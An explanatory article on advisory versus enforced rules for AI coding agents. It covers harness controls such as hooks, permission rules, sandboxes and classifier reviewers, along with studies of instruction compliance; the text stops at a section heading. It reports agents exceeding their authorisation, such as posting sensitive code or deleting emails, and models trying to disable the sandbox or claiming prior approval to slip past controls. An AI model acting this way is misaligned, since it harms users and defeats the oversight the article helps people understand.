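# How users discover which AI agent rules are enforced and which are only advisory

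## What makes a rule for an AI agent enforced or advisory?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or making purchases. Users give agents rules, which can be advisory or enforced. An *advisory rule* is one that the model reads and may or may not follow, with nothing outside the model to stop a breach. An *enforced rule* is backed by something outside the acting model, such as a setting in the surrounding software, that stops or holds every action the rule covers, whatever the model decides. Either kind can be worded as "never do this", and users often learn which kind they had only after an agent has done the forbidden thing.

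A language model on its own only produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as having no memory between calls and no loop, and says it can express the intent to use a tool but needs other software to carry that out. This software, the *harness*, supplies the model's context (the text the model receives before it responds), takes in the actions the model requests, and executes or refuses them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, summarizes the relation as agent = model + harness. For example, Anthropic's glossary describes its coding agent Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

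A *tool call* is a model's request for the harness to carry out one action, such as running a shell command. An *instruction file* is a text file of rules and project facts that the harness puts into the model's context. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and other agents use AGENTS.md or Cursor rules. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance.

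Harnesses differ in how much they control beyond that text. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes that a system counts as a harness only if it has at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Among the systems that Barbaste and colleagues compared, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines of code, meets this condition by limiting cost and steps, but neither limit restricts what a command does. OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and operating-system isolation.

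### The path of one tool call

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to get a JavaScript package ready for release, and the project's CLAUDE.md contains the line "never run npm publish", a command that uploads a package to a registry where other people can install it. Late in the task, the model concludes that a release includes publishing. The command then has to pass several points where it could be stopped before anything reaches the registry.

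1. **Context.** Before the model responds, the harness assembles the text it will receive: the user's request, the instruction file and descriptions of the available tools. A user who has denied the whole shell tool has already stopped the command here, because Claude Code then removes the tool from the model's context.

2. **Request.** The model writes out a tool call with the name of the tool (Bash, the shell) and the command. It may also decline to do so, because it has read the line in CLAUDE.md. If the line does nothing at this point, it has no force of its own further along.

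3. **Hooks.** A *hook* is a script or other check that the harness runs at a fixed point. Claude Code passes the requested call to any hooks that the user has registered to run before a tool call. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* gives the convention: a script that ends with exit code 2 blocks the call, and one that ends with code 0 has no objection, which is not the same as approval.

4. **Permission rules.** A *permission rule* is a setting by which the harness allows, asks about or denies tool calls that match a stated pattern. According to the permissions page of Anthropic, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match settles the outcome. A narrow allow rule cannot carve an exception out of a broad deny rule.

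5. **Review.** If no rule has settled the matter, Claude Code may need a decision from someone or something else. In Manual mode the user sees an *approval prompt*, a request to allow or refuse this one call before it runs. In auto mode an *automated reviewer* decides instead: a model separate from the acting one, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

6. **Execution.** The harness runs the command. If the user has switched on a *sandbox*, the operating system restricts which files and network addresses the command can reach, and the same restrictions hold for any further process that the command starts.

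7. **Result.** The output goes back into the model's context and the model decides what to do next. Hooks can run at this point as well, but they cannot undo an upload.

Whenever the harness refuses a call, it produces a *block message*, which may go to the model, the user or both. The model can then try something else. The service that receives the call may also refuse it, even if the harness allowed it. For example, a code host can reject pushes to a protected branch.

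Other harnesses arrange the middle of this path differently but reach similar outcomes. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness for embedding agents in other programs, writes the permission step as a function:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments of a call, Σ the current state of the run and P the active policy. The function takes a proposed call and returns one of three answers. This step is a control because the acting model's opinion of whether the call is acceptable is not one of the four inputs. An implementation can still let that opinion affect the result. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) includes the case of a model that sets a "disable sandbox" flag on its own call, or writes "already approved" in the call's description. A harness that accepted either without checking it would make an enforced rule advisory.

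According to the same work, rules can come from the user, the project, the organisation and other tools, and deny rules, hooks, reviewers and approval requests can produce conflicting results for a single call. Claude Code usually applies the stricter result. A deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other, and a deny rule still applies when a hook in a settings file returns "allow".

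### Who decides, and does the decision bind?

The word "enforced" combines two questions that are better treated separately. The first is who or what decides whether an action complies with the rule, which can be the acting model, a second model, fixed code or a person. The second is whether that decision is binding, meaning that an action judged to break the rule cannot go ahead. Six common arrangements compare as follows.

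| Arrangement | Who decides whether the action complies? | Does the decision bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The acting model | No |
| Reminder-only hook | The acting model, after a script has added text to its context | No |
| Blocking hook or permission rule | Usually fixed code | Yes, for the calls it matches |
| Sandbox | Fixed code in the operating system | Yes, for commands that run inside it |
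| Automated reviewer | A second model | Yes, for the calls that reach it, though the user can lift many blocks |
| Approval prompt | A person | Yes, for that call |

A hook that only adds a reminder is advisory, though it can look like enforcement because its script runs every time. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that adds "use Bun, not npm" to the context after the harness has summarised a long conversation. The code guarantees that the sentence appears, but not that the model's next command uses Bun. *ActPlane* (2026), a system that applies agent policies inside the operating system, builds this distinction into its rule language. A rule marked "notify" guides the agent without preventing anything, while rules marked "block" or "kill" enforce a prohibition.

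Reminders can still change behaviour a good deal. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four pairings of agent and model on rules that open-source projects set for AI contributors. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a disclosure rule 37% of the time unaided and 77% of the time in a condition called Quote. But compliance with a rule that required the agent to hand work over stayed at 0% for all four pairings in every condition, including those with reminders.

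An enforced rule can still be unpredictable, as with the automated reviewer. If the classifier blocks a call, the acting model cannot overrule it. But the classifier's decision is a model's judgement and depends on what the conversation contains at that moment. When a user types "don't push" into the chat, the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. According to Anthropic, this boundary is not stored as a rule. The classifier rereads the transcript at each check, so the boundary can be lost if the harness summarises the conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who wants a hard guarantee, and says that auto mode as a whole "does not guarantee safety".

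This matters more than it did a year ago because many people now get the reviewer by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for four subscription plans in August 2026, and later versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a setting specifies another mode.

Approval prompts are also binding but not predictable, since one person may refuse what a colleague allows. The name of a mechanism doesn't always show who or what makes the decision. For example, Claude Code lets users write hooks that use a model instead of a script to judge a tool call. These hooks can block a call as firmly as a script can, but they may treat two similar calls differently. A permission rule produces the same result for the same command text every time, and for users who want to know in advance what will happen, that may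 matter as much as the power to block.

### Two rules compared

Some rules can use any of the six arrangements, while others that look similar on the page fit hardly any. For example, a developer might well list "never run npm publish" and "never put customer secrets in logs" together.

The publishing rule forbids a command that can be recognised by its text, without interpretation. A deny rule written `Bash(npm publish *)` matches the command with or without options, and also within a longer line such as `npm test && npm publish`. Anthropic documents that the rule matches the usual wording of the command but not every way of starting the program. A blocking hook can search for the same text. An approval prompt also works well, because the person answering it sees the forbidden command. The sandbox is less suitable. It could block the registry's network address, but packages that the project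 needs may come from the same address.

An automated reviewer can also apply the publishing rule, which complicates the first row of the table. When Claude Code itself sends a call to the classifier, the classifier also receives CLAUDE.md and the user's messages. An instruction in CLAUDE.md that the acting model can ignore may therefore also influence a second model, whose decision is binding.

The rule about secrets forbids a result, and someone has to judge whether that result has occurred. An access token is a secret, a customer's home address probably is, and the name of a customer with an unannounced merger might be. A line of code that logs a whole user record may be harmless today but leak passwords after somebody adds a field. Timing is also a problem, because the agent edits a source file but the secret reaches the log later, when the program runs, perhaps on a server that the harness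 does not control.

No pattern over tool calls can capture all that. A hook could scan edits for strings in the format of known credentials, which would catch some tokens but no addresses. A sandbox can keep the agent away from files of customer data, but it can't tell a safe log line from an unsafe one. The automated reviewer comes closer, because the classifier's default list includes printing a live credential into a file and committing a change that would send secrets outside the repository when it runs. But according to Anthropic, ordinary edits inside the working directory skip the classifier, so it may never examine the edit that adds the faulty line. A person reviewing the edit can apply the rule if they know what the user record contains.

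Most rules are therefore left to the instruction file. Anthropic likewise advises organisations to put blocks on specific tools, commands and file paths in the permission settings, and reminders about data handling in CLAUDE.md.

### Why people use both kinds

A developer can write a rule as a sentence in a few seconds, without learning a pattern language, and can include reasons and exceptions. "Don't touch the billing code unless a test is failing there" is a sensible instruction but very hard to express as a permission rule. A sentence can also cover situations that its author never listed. Even among security rules retrieved from public CLAUDE.md files, Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, estimated that only about 4–16% had a matching control, meaning a built-in setting that can apply the whole of a written rule without extra code.

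Models do not always follow written instructions. Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked agents' commits against the instruction files of their repositories and found average compliance of 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. They regard these figures as optimistic because most of their checks were lenient, and differences between the repositories may explain part of the gap between agents. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance with even a trivial instruction tended to fall as the agent wrote more code within a session. It suggests using hooks to repeat the rule partway through and checking the finished code automatically.

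Controls still apply when the model makes a mistake or is misled. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection), and Anthropic points out that sandbox restrictions still apply after such an attack succeeds. However, controls can also block harmless actions. For example, a deny rule on every `aws` command also blocks the one that lists files.

*ZORO* (2026), which presents a tool for making coding agents follow rules, reports that the developers it studied had less trouble expressing their intent than trusting the agent to follow it. Many setups therefore give one rule both an enforced and an advisory form. For example, a deny rule stops `npm publish`, and a sentence in CLAUDE.md explains that releases go through a different process, so the model has less reason to look for another way to publish.

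That pairing also makes enforced and advisory rules hard to tell apart. A new team member who opens CLAUDE.md finds the line about publishing and the line about customer secrets in the same typeface, both using the word "never". A deny rule in a settings file that the newcomer hasn't opened may enforce one of them, or neither may be enforced. CLAUDE.md alone doesn't show which is the case.

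## Does writing a rule show whether anything enforces it?

The developer who wrote those two lines may know no more than the newcomer about whether anything enforces them. Claude Code gives no response when someone types a rule into CLAUDE.md, and any permission rule that enforces it is in another file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a team's shared permission rules go in `.claude/settings.json`, while a developer's personal ones go in `.claude/settings.local.json`, which stays out of the repository. A colleague who clones the repository can therefore lack the deny rule that blocks `npm publish` on the developer's machine.

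Both lines also reach the model in the same form. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes how Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a message to the model, after an introduction that includes the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". This wording covers every line in the file, whether or not a control also enforces that line. People who write instruction files also have no agreed way to mark which rules are enforced. Voria et al. cite a study of 466 projects that found no established structure for these files.

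Yan measured how many of the security rules in such files a built-in control could apply.

### What counts as a match

On 14 August 2026 Yan searched GitHub for files named CLAUDE.md. Yan examined 647 repositories and kept 481 after removing forks, very short files and files that were mostly not in English. A program split the files into lines and sentences and kept those with rule words such as "must", "never", "only", "do not" and "ask before", which left 4,661 candidate segments.

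A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, classified each segment by whether an agent that ignored it could harm security or privacy and, if so, whether a matching control existed. The model used a fixed table of documented controls and had to name the control for each match. It classified 870 segments as security-related and matched 144 of them to a control.

Two security practitioners checked 180 segments without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The sample contained 60 segments that the model had classed as unrelated to security, 60 security rules without a match and 60 with one. These groups differed greatly in size in the full set (3,791, 726 and 144), so Yan weighted the practitioners' answers accordingly. Both practitioners considered 115 of the segments to be security rules, and they agreed on whether a match existed for 111 of those.

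A control matches a rule only if it covers the same action and target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and the person who must approve it. A control does not match if it covers these only by blocking many safe actions too.

The rule "Do not run rails credentials" forbids a command that gives access to a project's stored passwords and keys in the web framework Ruby on Rails. Because the ban has no exceptions, a deny rule that matches the text of the command covers everything the author asked for.

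No built-in control corresponds to the rule "Never commit secrets or tokens". A permission rule can match the command `git commit` or a file path, but none of the built-in controls checks what a commit contains. Denying all commits would block harmless ones too. Denying access to the file that holds the project's keys would help, but the agent might still commit a token that someone had pasted into the chat. To enforce the whole rule, the developer has to add something, such as a scanner that searches each commit for secrets.

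A few extra words can leave a written instruction with no matching permission rule. A deny rule matches "never run npm publish", but no rule matches "run npm publish only when cutting a release". A deny rule would block releases too, and an ask rule would interrupt every time, because neither can detect whether a release is under way. "Commit and push only when asked" does have a match, because the condition is what the user wants, and an ask rule on the git commands checks that with the user.

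### How many rules have a match

Under the strictest standard, 4.4% of the retrieved security rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6–6.7%). The figure was 14.3% when one practitioner labelled the sample more loosely, accepting a control that could target the right command, path or domain even if it did not cover the whole rule. The language model's labels gave 16.6%. Yan's range of about 4–16% comes from these three estimates.

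Most of this spread comes from the definition of a match. The model found every match that the practitioners accepted, but they rejected about two-thirds (weighted) of the matches it reported. Its instructions were to count uncertain cases as matches. In a typical error, it counted a match because a deny rule could block the command, even though the deny rule could not express a condition attached to it. The 4.4% figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether a control can apply a rule exactly as written, but it is too low for someone who would accept a rough substitute.

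Only the model's labels cover all 870 rules, so Yan used them for the breakdown by security issue. The percentages below are therefore probably too high.

| Security issue | Rules | Share with a match, by the model's labels | A rule without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands | 248 | 31.5% | "delete the team only after all members have shut down" |
| Network access | 34 | 26.5% | "programs must execute fully offline once validated" |
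| Secrets and credentials | 140 | 20.0% | "never store API keys in plaintext JSON in production" |
| Authorisation and approval | 290 | 6.9% | "one service module must never use another's database layer" |
| Other | 104 | 5.8% | "do not use eval() or assign directly to document.cookie" |
| Personal data | 54 | 5.6% | "never log passwords, tokens, IBAN, or customer location" |

The order of the rows is uncertain. When one practitioner sorted a sample of the rules into the same six categories, the weighted agreement with the model was only 57.1%. The model had put many rules that the practitioner classed as authorisation under destructive commands. The examples still suggest why the shares differ. Rules against destruction often name a command, which permission rules can match, while rules about personal data usually describe content, which no built-in control inspects.

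The wording of a rule is a poor guide to whether it has a matching control. By the model's labels, 25% of rules whose first rule word was "always" had one, compared with 23% for "never", 19% for "do not", 11% for "only" and 7% for "must", with wide and overlapping margins of error. Changing "do not" to "never" makes a rule more emphatic but doesn't make a control available.

Yan repeated the measurement on CLAUDE.md files from *Agent READMEs* (2025), an earlier study with its own collection of instruction files. The model found matches for 25.1% of the security rules (20.8–30.0%), compared with 16.6% in the first set. Much of the difference came from rules about destructive commands, 51.8% of which had a match. No practitioner checked the second set, so the 25.1% is comparable with the 16.6% but not with the 4.4%. If the model counted matches as loosely as before, the strict figure for these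 files would be far lower.

### What the percentages leave out

GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance, so the 481 files are not a random sample. Of the repositories, 58% had no stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), and 93% of the security rules came from repositories created in 2025 or 2026. Large, established projects may write different rules.

The search for rule words also missed 32 (33.7%) of the 95 security rules that a practitioner found by reading 50 of the files in full. The missed rules included some phrased as flat statements and some split between a heading and the text below it. Nobody knows whether controls match these rules at the same rate as the rules the search found.

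*Agent READMEs* found security content in only 14.8% of the instruction files it examined. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 repositories, found that rules most often concern code conventions, building the software and the agent's workflow. The most common specific subject was checking the work before declaring it done, which appeared in 49.7% of the repositories with instructions. Yan's percentages don't apply to rules on these other subjects.

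The definition of a matching control excludes hooks, because a hook that runs a script needs code and a hook that uses a model relies on judgement instead of a fixed rule. A rule with "no matching control" may therefore still be enforceable. The model labelled 446 of the 870 rules (51.3%) as checkable with additional code. No practitioner reviewed these labels, and Yan warns against treating them as an estimate of how much of the gap code could close.

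Yan recorded whether a control exists but not whether anyone had switched it on, which is the most important omission for users. A project with "do not run rails credentials" in its CLAUDE.md may have no deny rule for that command, while a project with "never commit secrets" may run a scanner on every commit. The share of rules actually enforced in these projects could be lower than 4.4% or well above 16%.

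### The "write-only" argument

Yan calls CLAUDE.md a *write-only channel* because a developer can put a security requirement into it but gets no feedback. In ordinary software, Yan argues, the developer can tell from compiler results, test results and logs whether a requirement took effect, but writing "Never put customer secrets in logs" in CLAUDE.md produces no such evidence. To find out whether a control could enforce the rule, the developer has to read separate documentation on permissions and sandboxing, which even Yan's table of controls misrepresented in places.

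*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* makes the related point that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed its rules. This problem is separate from whether the rules are enforced. A developer could review every change the agent makes and learn a good deal about whether it complies, but still not know whether anything would stop it from breaking a rule.

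The comparison somewhat overstates how much feedback ordinary software gives. A compiler checks only what the programming language can express, and tests cover only the requirements someone has written tests for. If a developer writes "never log passwords" in a code comment or a design document, no error appears there either. A deny rule or a blocking hook is closer to a test, and it does respond when the agent attempts something it covers.

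But software loads CLAUDE.md automatically, and an agent acts on it, often in the way the author wanted. The file also sits in the same project as configuration files that take effect when someone edits them. This supports Yan, because a developer has more reason to expect a line in CLAUDE.md to be binding than a line in a design document written for colleagues.

None of this shows that developers are mistaken about which rules are enforced. Yan claims that a developer *can* believe a rule is in force when nothing enforces it, and the study examined files without questioning the people who wrote them. Suppose three developers each write "never commit secrets", but only the first mistakenly thinks Claude Code will block such a commit. The second knows it won't and has installed a scanner. The third also knows it won't and accepts the risk because the project is a hobby.

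To separate them, a researcher would have to ask rule writers what would happen if the agent tried to break each rule, then compare the answers with their settings. Yan cites earlier access control research as a reason to expect errors. It found that people who write policies in natural language often intend more than the system can represent. That makes a mismatch between intention and enforcement likely, but the writer may know about it.

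### What is known about the authors

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, surveyed developers who had changed rule files for AI coding tools such as Cursor. They delivered 2,140 invitations and received 99 usable responses, so people with strong views about rules may be over-represented. Of the respondents, 77.78% said they change their rule files to correct the AI's errors, and 48.48% said they add rules only when the AI makes mistakes. Many of these developers had therefore seen an agent do something wrong before they wrote a rule, and are unlikely to think that it always does what they want.

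In the project histories that Cai and colleagues examined, by contrast, only 32 (6.35%) of the 504 rule changes with a clear reason corrected the AI's behaviour. The researchers suggest that developers remember errors more than routine updates. The difference may also come partly from the selection, because they excluded about two-thirds of all the changes for lack of clear evidence about the reason. A developer who adds a prohibition after a frustrating session might not explain it in the commit message.

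In 22 of the 32 corrections, the developers responded to a misbehaving agent by adding a new rule instead of editing or deleting an old one. The survey included no questions about enforcement, so it doesn't show whether they thought the new rule would be binding, or knew it was only advice and considered it worth the few seconds it took to write.

For 160 rules whose effects were easy to check, average compliance in the project's commits rose from 49.14% before a rule was added or changed to 72.13% afterwards. Cai and colleagues caution that developers' own edits could account for part of the increase. Such an increase can give rule authors feedback on the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether anything enforces the rule, because it would look the same with or without a control.

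Others had less success, with 18 of the 99 survey respondents choosing an answer that covered both rules the AI frequently ignores and rules with harmful side effects. In the project histories, rules about security practices rarely changed, but 61.90% of the changes were deletions. Cai and colleagues think the developers who deleted these rules turned to testing and code-analysis tools instead. If so, some developers had realized that written rules were not enough, though a deletion could also mean that the rule was out of date.

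One respondent added a rule that the agent address them in a particular way, so that they would notice if it stopped. This is a simple test of whether the instructions are still in the model's context, but it does not show whether anything enforces them, since a model can use the right form of address and still break the next rule in the file.

Many people generate or copy their rules, which makes it harder to infer their beliefs from what the rules say. In the same survey, 71.72% of respondents said they generate rules with AI and then refine them, and 38.38% said they copy rules from other projects or templates. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) examined Cursor rules in 401 open-source repositories and found that 28.70% of the lines were exact duplicates. For example, one project had copied "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from the repository of a software library it used. The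 library's developers chose the word "MUST", and the person who pasted the rule may never have considered how binding it was.

Jiang and Nam say the duplication suggests that developers "may be uncertain about the capabilities of AI". That is possible, but copying is also quick, and popular collections of ready-made rules encourage it. They mainly mean uncertainty about which information the agent can already find for itself. A developer could be unsure about that and still understand that a Cursor rule is advisory.

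One project in their sample bears more directly on enforcement. Its Cursor rules contained a step-by-step workflow with code for checks that the agent should complete before starting work. Jiang and Nam point out that Cursor rules could not execute such logic at the time, although Cursor later added hooks. The developers who wrote the rules may have believed that the checks would run automatically, or they may have hoped that the model would carry them out when it read them.

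Interviews can get closer to what people think. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini CLI agent. One engineer realised only during the session that the agent could run scripts on his computer, and found this alarming. He had misunderstood the agent's abilities rather than a rule, but his case shows that a professional can start using an agent without knowing how much it can do.

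Two other participants tried to limit their agents. P9, a research and development engineer with two years' experience, removed the agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he did not intend. "Maybe you're not right always," he said of the agent. Before starting a debugging task, P11, a developer with one year's experience, wrote a configuration file that set out code style rules and how he expected the code to handle errors. He said the file gave him more confidence in reviewing the output.

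P11's confidence may have been justified. Code that follows a known style is easier to review, and he still intended to review it. He did not claim that the file would prevent anything. The study had only 15 participants, recruited partly through personal contacts, so it can't show how common either approach is. Bappy and colleagues describe both approaches under the heading of restricting the agent's permissions, but by their own account only P9 took a permission away.

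## Why can a rule that is always obeyed seem enforced?

P11's configuration file gave him confidence before the agent had followed any of it. A user whose agent has obeyed such a file for weeks has better grounds for confidence, but may go too far and infer "it can't run npm publish" from "it has never run npm publish". An enforced rule and an advisory rule that the model happens to obey leave the same history, because in both cases nothing reaches the registry. None of the studies discussed here counted how many users draw the stronger conclusion, but simple arithmetic shows how little a short history supports it.

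### What 20 clean occasions are worth

Suppose nothing enforces the publishing rule, and the model obeys it with probability 0.95, independently, each time it might publish. The chance that it obeys 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so more than a third of developers in this position would never see the model break the rule in those 20 cases.

Bayes' rule converts this into a probability of enforcement. Let p be the probability that the developer gave to enforcement at the start, q the chance that the model obeys an unenforced rule on one occasion, and n the number of clean occasions. If an enforced rule never lets a breach through, then:

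P(enforced | n clean occasions) = p / (p + (1 − p) × qⁿ)

If a developer initially thinks a rule is 50% likely to be enforced, seeing it obeyed on 20 occasions without a violation raises that probability to only about 74%. Many developers should start lower, since Yan found matching controls for only a small share of security rules. A developer who started at 10% would end at about 24%.

The result also depends on how obedient the model is. The table starts from even odds in each row.

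| Chance that the model obeys an unenforced rule on one occasion | Chance of 20 clean occasions without enforcement | Probability of enforcement after 20 clean occasions | Clean occasions needed for a 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 98.9% | 14 |
| 90% | 12.2% | 89.2% | 28 |
| 95% | 35.8% | 73.6% | 58 |
| 99% | 81.8% | 55.0% | 293 |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 50.5% | 2,943 |

The more reliably a model obeys a rule on its own, the less its obedience shows about whether the harness enforces that rule. If a model would obey 99.9% of the time anyway, seeing it obey 20 times in a row is almost no evidence of enforcement.

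Even 74% is too high for a developer who would notice any blocked attempt. If the model tries to publish on 5% of occasions, a deny rule should refuse about one call in every 20 occasions. A history with neither a breach nor a refusal means the model never tried. That has a 36% chance with or without the deny rule, so the developer should stay at even odds. A clean record favours enforcement only if the developer might have missed some refusals, or if the control keeps the model from trying at all, as when Claude Code removes a denied tool from the context. A single breach is much more informative because it shows that nothing stopped that call.

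Some users care only about how often the agent might break a rule, not why it obeys. If the agent has obeyed the rule on all 20 occasions observed, the 95% upper bound on its breach rate is still about 14%, because an agent with that breach rate would obey 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 occasions without a breach, and an agent with a 1% breach rate still has a 63% chance of at least one breach in the next 100 occasions.

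### Which occasions count

Here, n counts only the occasions when the agent could have broken the rule. For a rule about publishing, a session spent on a stylesheet doesn't count. If three of a developer's last 20 sessions involved a release, n is 3, and the probability that the rule is enforced rises from 50% to about 54%.

The occasions also have to resemble the ones the user cares about. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had an email agent that behaved for weeks on a test inbox and then began deleting messages from her much larger real one, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The smaller inbox may never have put the same strain on her instruction to wait for approval.

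Finally, the user may not notice every breach. If the agent breaks an advisory rule 5% of the time but the user notices only half of the breaches, the chance that the user sees none in 20 occasions rises to 60%. If the user initially thought the rule was equally likely to be enforced or advisory, the probability that it is enforced is then about 62%.

### How often agents follow written rules

The 95% figure was an assumption, and measured rates are mostly lower. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks, three times each. It distinguishes six sources of instructions for an agent: the harness's built-in prompt, the system prompt, tool descriptions, reusable skill descriptions, project files such as CLAUDE.md, and the user's messages. Users usually cannot edit the built-in prompt, so the study placed its rules in the other five. Each task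 came with 25–35 rules, but the agent had a real opportunity to follow or break only 10–27 of them.

Average compliance ranged from 72.1% for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Agents broke rules that forbid an action or cap a quantity, such as "never do this", 20.8% of the time. These percentages are less reliable than they look because a language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when the researchers tried a different judge on 116 of them, the two judges agreed on only 62.1%. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same judge assessed them all.

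In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues gave nine older models contradictory rules in different places. Rules in system prompts, project files and user messages tied for highest precedence, followed by those in tool descriptions and then those in skill descriptions. A model could therefore obey a rule in a skill description every time until somebody added a contradictory line to CLAUDE.md.

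*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, from July 2026, used 106 real issues from 49 open-source repositories. Compliance depended heavily on what the rule asked for. Without extra prompting, none of the four pairings of agent and model ever declined to contribute to a project that bans AI contributions. Compliance with rules that require certain checks before submission ranged from 4% for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex to 92% for Codex with GPT-5.5. The samples were small, with 25–30 valid runs for most combinations. By the study's own calculation, even 0 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate as high as 11.6%. (That is a two-sided bound, so it is slightly wider than the one-sided bounds above.)

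Such differences make it risky to use an average as the value of q for a particular rule. Suppose a model always obeys half of a project's rules and obeys the other half 60% of the time. Average compliance is 80%, and with that as q, the table above would suggest that a rule with 20 clean occasions is almost certainly enforced. But a rule that the model obeys 60% of the time has almost no chance of a record like that, so the rules with clean records are the ones the model always obeys anyway.

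The largest of these experiments tested whether agents stay within what their users have authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and developed them into 286 tasks in ten fields, including office work, shopping, finance and software. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account. The test environment was designed to leave such actions possible, but every task could also be completed using only authorised actions.

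Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs. The agent did something outside its authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. A language model judged the runs, and a human who labelled 100 of them without seeing its answers agreed with it on 97.

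This rate doesn't measure how often agents break explicit prohibitions. In the forum case, the user never wrote "do not post", so the agent had to infer the limit from the request. Zhang and colleagues also built the tasks around pressures that had made agents misbehave before, so the rate in everyday use could be lower. Most of the pressures were ordinary, though. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under harmless pressure and in 17.6% when the environment contained a malicious instruction. An agent that has always obeyed a rule can therefore break it even when no one is attacking it.

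A user who checks only that the work is finished and nothing is broken would miss many of these breaches. The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs in which it completed the task, and 36.6% of all unauthorised runs came from tasks in which that action did no direct harm.

The study also suggests that repeating one task is a poor substitute for testing different tasks. The researchers ran 30 tasks three times in each configuration. Of the 720 combinations of agent and task, 24.3% had at least one unauthorised run. If each run had carried an independent 19.2% risk, the figure would have been about 47%. The breaches were probably concentrated in particular combinations, so an agent that behaves well on a task will tend to behave well on it again. Twenty successful runs of the same release script may therefore provide little more evidence than a few.

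### Obedience without the rule

An agent may also comply with a rule that has no influence on it. To see how common this was, Huang and colleagues ran tasks with rules withheld and recorded what nine models did by default. Where this evidence was missing, they mostly relied on earlier manual labels. All 12 models in the main test did worse on rules that opposed default behaviour, with compliance of 66.1–78.6%, on average 5.8 points below their overall scores. These rules supplied about half of the verdicts behind the overall scores, so the gap between them and the remaining rules was roughly 12 points.

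*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* reports that agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%). Codex with GPT-5.5 still ran the required checks 92% of the time, and the rate was the same when the researchers copied the rule into a file that the agent loads automatically. A maintainer who saw only the second set of runs could easily have concluded that the rule caused the agent to run the checks.

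The most direct way to find out is to remove a rule and repeat the task. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, did this with a personal repository for job applications, language study and administration, which three agent tools edited daily. For each of five past failures, he made two copies of the repository, one from just before the fix and one with only the fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy, for a total of 30 runs.

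| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check before each commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a newer log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check before each commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Destroying unsaved work with `git reset --hard` | Blocking hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
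| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those it did not fail, with or without the fix. Only the task with the reversed decision shows the agent obeying without a written rule. Both cover-letter copies contained a written ban on em-dashes, so comparing them tested only the automatic check. In the fourth task, the agent never attempted the destructive command, so the hook had nothing to block.

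The result for written rules therefore rests on one rule and three runs without it. Zero failures in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. The original failures also happened with Claude Opus models and in another vendor's tool. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi presents the results as exploratory and acknowledges that his reconstructed prompts may have missed whatever triggered those failures. Still, someone who watched only the three runs with the rule would have seen perfect obedience, even though the runs without it looked the same.

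The written rule about time estimates also made no difference with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model disobeyed it. The model overestimated the time by at least a factor of two in two of three runs without the rule and in two of three with it.

### Asking the agent

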